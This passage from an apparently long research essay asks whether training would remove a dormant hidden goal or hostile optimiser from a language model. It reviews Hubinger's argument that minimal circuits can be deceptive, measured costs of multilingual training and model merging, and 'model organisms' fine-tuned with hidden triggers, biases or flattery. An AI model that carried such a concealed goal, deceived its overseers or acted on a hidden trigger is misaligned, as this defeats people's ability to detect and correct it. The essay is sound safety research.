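For storage, by contrast, the 10⁻⁷ nats in the scaling estimate are an improvement the network would gain by using the same parameters for something else. Weakening the function by 1% does not store 1% of another fact. The loss has a slope here only when gradients from the training text reach those weights and begin to turn them into something useful. If the weights are inactive on all the training text, they receive no gradient and the loss is flat in those directions, however valuable the space would be, so only weight decay can remove the function.

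### Fit against complexity

Even an ideal learner does not judge a network by its loss alone. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes how it weighs accuracy against complexity. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use this formula for the score of a solution, where lower is better:

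score ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss and *λ* is the local learning coefficient. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines *λ* using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power *λ*. A parameter that needs a precise value increases *λ* by at most one half, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

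For 20 trillion tokens, log *n* is about 31. An accuracy advantage of 10⁻⁷ nats per token adds up to 2 million nats, enough to offset an increase in *λ* of at most about 65,000. Setting 10 million parameters precisely could raise *λ* by as much as 5 million. An ideal learner would therefore leave most of the slice unused, unless the parameters could produce the same improvement with much less precision. This estimate applies the formula far from the limit it describes, in which the network stays fixed while the number of independent examples keeps growing. Here there are only 20 tokens per parameter.

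A dormant function in those vacant weights does not raise *λ* either. Changing its weights does not change the training loss, so they are flat directions like those that could undermine the Scientist AI argument. The function is still penalized because few settings of the vacant weights produce a working goal. If a goal takes 38,000 bits to specify, about as much as the rank-one misalignment adapter could hold, it occupies a fraction 2⁻³⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the available volume. That is a penalty of about 26,000 nats, far more than enough to make the goal improbable for an ideal learner, but it does not grow with the amount of data.

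Gradient descent is not an ideal learner, but an experiment by Carroll and colleagues shows how closely it resembles one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of paired inputs and outputs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the network had to predict the output, a single number. Within a sequence, the same hidden linear rule, plus noise, produced every output from its input. The rules came from a fixed list of *M*. One solution estimates the rule from scratch and works for any rule. A more accurate solution identifies which of the *M* rules is in use, but it gets more complex as the list grows.

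With few rules, the networks learned the specialised solution directly. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached the general solution and later switched to the specialised one, as the formula predicts when a simpler solution competes with a more accurate one. The researchers estimated *λ* from how much the loss rose when they disturbed the weights. The specialised solution's *λ* increased with the number of rules, and it exceeded the general solution's *λ* from about the number of rules at which the networks began to approach the general solution first.

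But with 362 or more rules, the networks kept the general solution until training ended, although the formula predicts that enough data will always favour the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the networks lacked capacity or training time, or whether gradient descent does not follow the formula. Training therefore may not reach a solution that is only slightly more accurate. They also note that this trade-off does not by itself explain grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution with the same loss.

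### The smallest circuit that does the job

Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that predicts well could contain a hostile optimiser. These doubts about training don't apply to his question, because it assumes a perfect search. *Open question* gives two versions of an argument that the smallest circuit could not contain one. The first is that a smaller circuit could skip the optimiser's reasoning about whether to predict well. The second is that the optimiser has to do the work of prediction somewhere, so it already contains a smaller circuit that does this work and could be used alone.

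Christiano also explained why this is hard to prove. The parts of the computation may be tangled together, and in the extreme case the optimiser could be cryptographically obfuscated. Then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into the smaller one, even if the smaller one exists, so a proof would have to show that it exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, working with Christiano's guidance, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His argument depends on tasks that require learning, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples":

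1. Suppose that, for some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit that scores well enough on average works by searching for a model that fits the examples and then running it.
2. Being small itself does not make the circuit search for small models. It may search for simple ones, and a very simple program can be a powerful optimiser with an aim of its own.
3. Suppose that on at least one task the model it finds is deceptive.
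4. Combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. The score on the large task is the average score on the originals, so the same circuit is still the smallest that scores well enough, and it still behaves deceptively on the bad task.

The last step is sound, but the conclusion depends on the two suppositions. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the definition of deception and would hold for any other property of a circuit.

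Another commenter doubted the first. The commenter argued that a circuit containing the right answers, or good shortcuts to them, would not need to search for them, so the reasoning that removes deception from the smallest circuit should also remove the search. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every task while a learning procedure stays the same size, so the learning procedure should be smaller once there are enough tasks. His example was finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to imagine a table being smaller than gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a pure table would be larger but still expected a collection of specialised shortcuts to be smaller than a general search.

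If Hubinger is right, the pressure towards small circuits does not cause the deception, but it also does not apply to the inner search, which selects models by its own criterion. He suggested looking for a form of training that would make the inner search favour small circuits too. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reviews this line of work and considers further ways to apply the pressure to the inner search. Nobody has shown that such a method works. The original question also remains open, because nobody has proved either of Hubinger's suppositions for a realistic set of tasks.

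### Networks far from minimal

In the smallest circuit that performs a task, every gate is necessary by definition. A neural network, however, has a fixed size, and an ordinary one passes each token through all its layers whether or not they do anything useful. Removing a function that does not help, such as ten steps of scheming, therefore saves no computation. Removing it helps training only if the function was interfering with something else, if prediction can use the freed capacity, or if the weights that implemented it shrink.

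The argument for removing the hostile part therefore shows only that a network without it is better, and for a large network the difference may be very small. Training also has to reach that better network in small steps. If the goal and the predictions depend on the same weights, weakening the goal could make the predictions worse at first, and gradient descent would tend not to make the change even though a better network without the goal exists.

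A network's large size does less to weaken Hubinger's argument. The argument assumes a network that can learn from examples in its input, and transformers have already learned linear rules this way. This ability lowers the loss, so neither weight decay nor the gradients would remove it. A harmful aim that arose during such learning on unusual inputs might have almost no weights of its own for training to change.

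## What added functions have cost when measured

Nobody has measured how much a hidden goal raises a predictor's loss. But engineers often add abilities to a network, and some have measured how much its other abilities got worse.

### Many languages in one network

The most evidence comes from networks that learn several languages. Such a network has to store a vocabulary and a grammar for each language, and its performance in every language can fall as more are added. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

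Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied it as part of a project with 774 training runs, on networks with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained networks on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and compared them with networks trained on a single language. They fitted the loss in any one language with

*L* = *L*∞ + *AK*^*φ*/*N*^*α* + *BK*^*ψ*/*D*^*β*

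where *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. With one language, this is the Chinchilla law. The fitted value of *φ* was 0.11 and that of *ψ* was −0.04.

The first exponent measures competition for capacity. Quadrupling the number of languages, with nothing else changed, multiplies the size term by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16%. The second exponent measures transfer, which is how much training on text in one language improves results in another. The same quadrupling shrinks the data term by about 5%, as if the network had been trained on more text in each language.

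A network would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. Each language would have 32% less text than before, and transfer between languages would make up for the difference. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, only slightly less than the four times needed to train four separate networks, each with a quarter of the languages. But the separate networks would need four times the parameters in total, instead of 1.4 times. Most of what a network needs to handle a new language must therefore already be in it.

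The penalty shrinks as the network grows, because the size term is divided by *N*^*α*. The published figures imply that *α* is about 0.45, so adding the same languages to a network ten times as large raises the loss by about a third as much. More training text also reduces the penalty, but Longpre and colleagues found that a larger network reduces it more.

How much two languages interfere with each other in a network depends on what they share, such as a script. Longpre and colleagues trained networks on two languages in equal parts and worked out how many tokens they needed to match a network trained on only one of the languages. If the second language neither helped nor hurt, the number would double. On average, it rose to 2.23 times the single-language number for languages with the same script and 2.39 times for languages with different scripts, although most of the figures behind these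 averages are estimates from fine-tuning experiments. When two languages did interfere with each other, the effect was weaker in larger networks.

### When added languages cost nothing measurable

Those mixtures gave every language an equal share of the text. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, instead kept the amount of English fixed. They trained 3-billion-parameter networks on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and divided the rest among a growing number of languages. One series of networks used shares that reflected how much text exists in each language, while the other used larger shares for rare languages.

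| Languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, rare languages boosted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural shares, going from 25 languages to 400 left the English loss unchanged. The rarest languages had so little text that the network may hardly have learned them, like the biographies that fell below the threshold for storage. With boosted shares, the loss rose by 0.032 nats. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, removing 30% of the parameters from a 3-billion-parameter network would raise its loss by about the same amount. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to both limited capacity and the noisy text available in rare languages, so capacity may account for only part of it.

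Another of their experiments separated competition for capacity from competition for training text. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, increasing the share of English eventually raised the loss in other languages, because they had less text. But when the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, their loss barely changed. These networks had 1.1 billion parameters, and networks with 3 billion showed a similar pattern. The added text also made training longer, which could have hidden a small effect of competition for capacity.

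When Foroutan and colleagues introduced some languages partway through training, the loss in the earlier languages rose, then recovered as training on all of them continued. Adding a function to a finished network also raises the loss on what the network learned earlier, but that loss doesn't recover unless engineers keep training the network on ordinary text.

Model size has a similar effect in fine-tuning. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding languages generally kept performance stable or improved it. The only clear decline was on a task that involved calling software tools, where the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best with four or five languages and slightly worse with more. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models did not decline.

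The measured penalties for adding a language are modest, even though a language is a far larger addition than most hidden goals would be. But every language lowers the loss on part of the training text, so training favors building it efficiently and sharing its parts with other languages. Training would not do the same for a hidden goal, because the goal would not lower the loss.

### Packing tasks into shared weights

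Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to fit separate tasks into one network. PackNet, a method from 2018, trained an image classifier on one task, pruned it, froze the remaining weights and trained the freed ones on the next task. It added three tasks to a classifier of everyday photographs, with accuracy close to that of separate networks. Each new task had fewer free weights than the last, so there was a firm limit on the number of tasks.

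Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, let all the tasks use all the weights. Each task has its own key, which can be a random pattern of plus and minus signs. The network multiplies the inputs to each layer by the current task's signs, and training adjusts the shared weights with those signs in place. Under a different task's key, the first task's contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. The remaining noise grows roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, so accuracy falls gradually instead of dropping sharply at a fixed limit. Cheung and colleagues found that many models could share the weights and each could train for thousands of steps without much effect on the others.

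SupSup, from 2020, handled thousands of tasks with fixed random weights. For each task, it stored a list of which weights to switch off. Because most of the information was in these lists, the number of tasks is weak evidence of how much the weights could hold. The engineers could also supply the right list or key from outside, whereas a hidden function would have to detect its own trigger.

Engineers now more often combine models after training them. They fine-tune copies of one base model on different subjects, subtract the base model's weights from each copy, and add an average of the differences back to the base. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 such mergers. The base models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the experts covered nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming. The average loss followed

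*L* = *L** + *B*/*N*^*β* + *A*/(*N*^*γ*(*k* + *b*))

where *k* is the number of experts and *b* is a small correction. The loss fell as more experts joined, with most of the improvement coming from the first five or six. Larger models had a lower loss at every *k* and needed fewer experts to get close to their best.

The last term comes from the differences between the experts. Each expert's change to the weights has a part shared with the others and a part of its own. Averaging *k* changes keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. Close to the base model, the loss depends on the square of any displacement, so the harm from the experts' differences also falls as 1/*k*. This harm is proportional to how sharply the loss curves in the directions where the experts differ, so differences along flat directions do no harm.

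Averaging nine experts keeps only a ninth of the change to each expert's weights, so the merged model does not contain nine functions at full strength. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured the loss only on the experts' own subjects. Their law therefore describes how well related skills combine, but not how much merging weakened the model's other abilities.

### Models with a hidden behaviour

Safety researchers sometimes give a language model a hidden behaviour to test methods of finding it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Few have reported whether adding the behaviour made the model worse at anything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that only four had fully reported a test of general knowledge and none had fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

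One of the four was a 2024 study of behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace reported that scores on three benchmarks shifted by 1 to 6%, some up and some down. Lost capacity could not raise a score, so at least the increases must come from noise or other effects of the additional training.

In a larger project, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 different behaviours, such as flattery. They used rank-64 adapters on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Such an adapter has about 830 million parameters, or 1.2% as many as the model, if it covers every large matrix. The researchers tested three of the finished models on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on average. The models also sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

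Storage can hardly explain a drop of 4.6%. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, training a 70-billion-parameter network with 1.2% fewer parameters would raise its loss by only about 0.0003 nats. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples probably changed how the models responded in general, and the tests detected that change.

Comparisons between training methods support this explanation. Wang, Bau and Wallace used two methods to train 8-billion-parameter Llama models to give biased answers to medical questions about patients of a particular sex, age or race. They compared only models that had learned the bias well enough. On a scale where the original model's medical accuracy is 1, models from the better method scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher than those from the other, depending on the bias.

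Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar difference in 80 models with 2 billion parameters, each of which another group had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions. A grader rated the quality of these models' conversation at 85.7% of the original model's. When they retrained the models on the same rules by a different method, general knowledge and conversation both improved significantly. The rules and the size of the network were the same, so much of the earlier damage was avoidable. Damage measured this way is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage caused by carrying the function than to the actual amount.

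Added functions can also do damage that benchmarks don't detect. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes an informal test of published models with added characters, hidden behaviours or emergent misalignment. Most did well on a broad test of knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably than the original models and had higher perplexity on a million tokens of web text. Perplexity directly measures how well a model predicts text, so this test comes closest of these to measuring excess loss.

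Other researchers disputed how much the results showed. One pointed out that perplexity is a poor measure for models tuned for conversation, since their developers no longer train them to predict web text. The same researcher also said that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. One 14-billion-parameter model had started to garble its written reasoning, but a developer of that model replied that the team had trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably explained the problem.

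Some of the added material appeared in outputs where it was irrelevant. Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 completions from one group of models and found that 15.2% mentioned a fictional company or AI system from the fine-tuning data. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% of the mentions had no connection to the prompt. This suggests that about 6% of all completions contained an irrelevant mention, which would raise a predictor's loss far more than unused weights would.

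### How small a cost a benchmark can detect

Benchmark scores measure loss very coarsely. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of average accuracy in networks with 150 million parameters. At that rate, an excess loss of 10⁻⁷ nats would lower accuracy by a few millionths of a percentage point.

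The benchmark averages that Foroutan and colleagues reported have errors of about 1.9 points, or 0.05 to 0.1 nats by the same conversion. That is at least 400,000 times the estimated increase in loss from giving up 10 million parameters in a trillion-parameter network. A benchmark that shows no decline is therefore compatible with an increase of 10⁻⁷ nats, 0.01 nats, or zero.

Measuring loss directly is much more precise, but separate training runs differ by chance. With natural shares, the English losses in the language experiment varied by up to 0.004 nats without any trend. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly large differences between three runs of the same set-up, in networks with about 154 million parameters. The method being tested, a short period of training on artificial languages, sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another. Comparing a single pair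 of networks could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about a small increase in loss.

Nearly all the model organisms also acquired their behaviour after pretraining, so their results don't include any learning the behaviour would have displaced during pretraining, and they may overstate the other costs. Most of the behaviours are simple tendencies, such as flattery or a fixed bias, that don't require a search over possible outputs. They therefore provide little evidence about the cost of pursuing a goal that requires planning.

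### Pretraining with and without added text

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closest to the right comparison in *Hubble*. They trained networks with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, then trained a second version of each on the same text with extra passages inserted. The passages included excerpts from books, biographies and test questions, some of which appeared up to 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one.

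The networks memorised many of the passages, and Wei and colleagues found no decline in general benchmark scores. An earlier study had found that repeated text can harm a language model considerably when it makes up more than 3% of the training data, but the passages made up far less than that.

The lack of a decline is expected from the earlier estimate of how reduced capacity affects loss. If the inserted text took up 1% of a network with a billion parameters, the loss would rise by an estimated 0.0013 nats, or about a twentieth of a percentage point in accuracy, which is too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

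Memorising added material did reduce performance on closely related material. On WinoGrande, a test that asks which word fits a blank in a sentence, networks that had memorised some of the questions did worse on questions they had not seen. The same happened in a few versions of another test. But learning one kind of passage hardly affected recall of other kinds. Wei and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different kind of passage, and each recalled its passages about as well as the network trained on all three kinds.

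They also varied when the passages appeared. If the passages appeared only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter network's training, later training on other text had erased them from the network by the end, as one would expect for a function that stops being useful.

Training text can also change behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the networks behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. These tendencies weakened but persisted through later training.

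In both projects, the added function helped the network predict part of its training data. A network that memorises an inserted passage has a lower loss when the passage appears again, and one that learns how fictional AI systems behave can better predict stories about them. Training would give no such reinforcement to a hidden goal that never helps prediction, so neither project measures the cost of carrying one.

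### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle the question compares two groups of networks with the same number of parameters, trained on the same text in the same order for the same number of updates. One group also has to carry an extra function. Researchers would measure both groups' loss on ordinary text that neither has seen, and repeat the comparison at several network sizes to find out how quickly the difference shrinks as networks grow.

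The function can be harmless, such as solving a puzzle written in invented symbols. The researchers would have to train it with a separate penalty, because adding examples of it to the training text would make the function useful for prediction. They would also have to exclude its examples from the comparison. If they later removed the penalty and continued training on text, they could also see whether the function faded and how fast the loss recovered.

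Additional groups of networks could separate the three ways an added function can raise a network's loss. Removing as many parameters as the function uses would measure the effect of storage alone. Skipping the function's share of the training updates would measure the effect of the learning it displaced. Any remaining excess loss would probably come from interference.

The main difficulty is chance variation. The five English losses with natural shares have a standard deviation of about 0.0018 nats. If runs of every size vary by this much, the number of networks needed in each group is

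*m* = 2 × (0.0018/*s*)²

where *s* is half the expected excess loss, so that the expected difference is twice its standard error. For an extra function that uses 10 million parameters, the earlier price estimates give:

| Parameters in the network | Expected excess loss (nats) | Networks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.0013 | 15 |
| 10 billion | 0.00006 | 7,200 |
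| 1 trillion | 0.0000001 | 2.6 billion |

A well-funded laboratory could run the experiments in the first two rows, although in practice the first would need a few runs to confirm how much the results vary. The experiment in the last row is impossible. Larger networks may vary less from run to run, and starting each pair from the same random weights might remove some of the variation, but these would not reduce it by a factor of billions.

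Researchers could instead make the function larger as the network grows. They could measure the excess loss from functions that take up 1, 3, 10 and 30% of the parameters and extrapolate to smaller shares. Even two or three network sizes would show whether the excess loss falls with size roughly as the Chinchilla law predicts.

The experiment would also need to compare different kinds of function. A network has to store a list of random answers from scratch, while a function that plays a game the network already predicts could reuse much of what the network has learned. If the second kind took up far less capacity, a hidden goal that reused the predictor's planning would probably take up little too. But the networks small enough for this experiment may be too small to plan well, which would leave little planning machinery for a goal to reuse.
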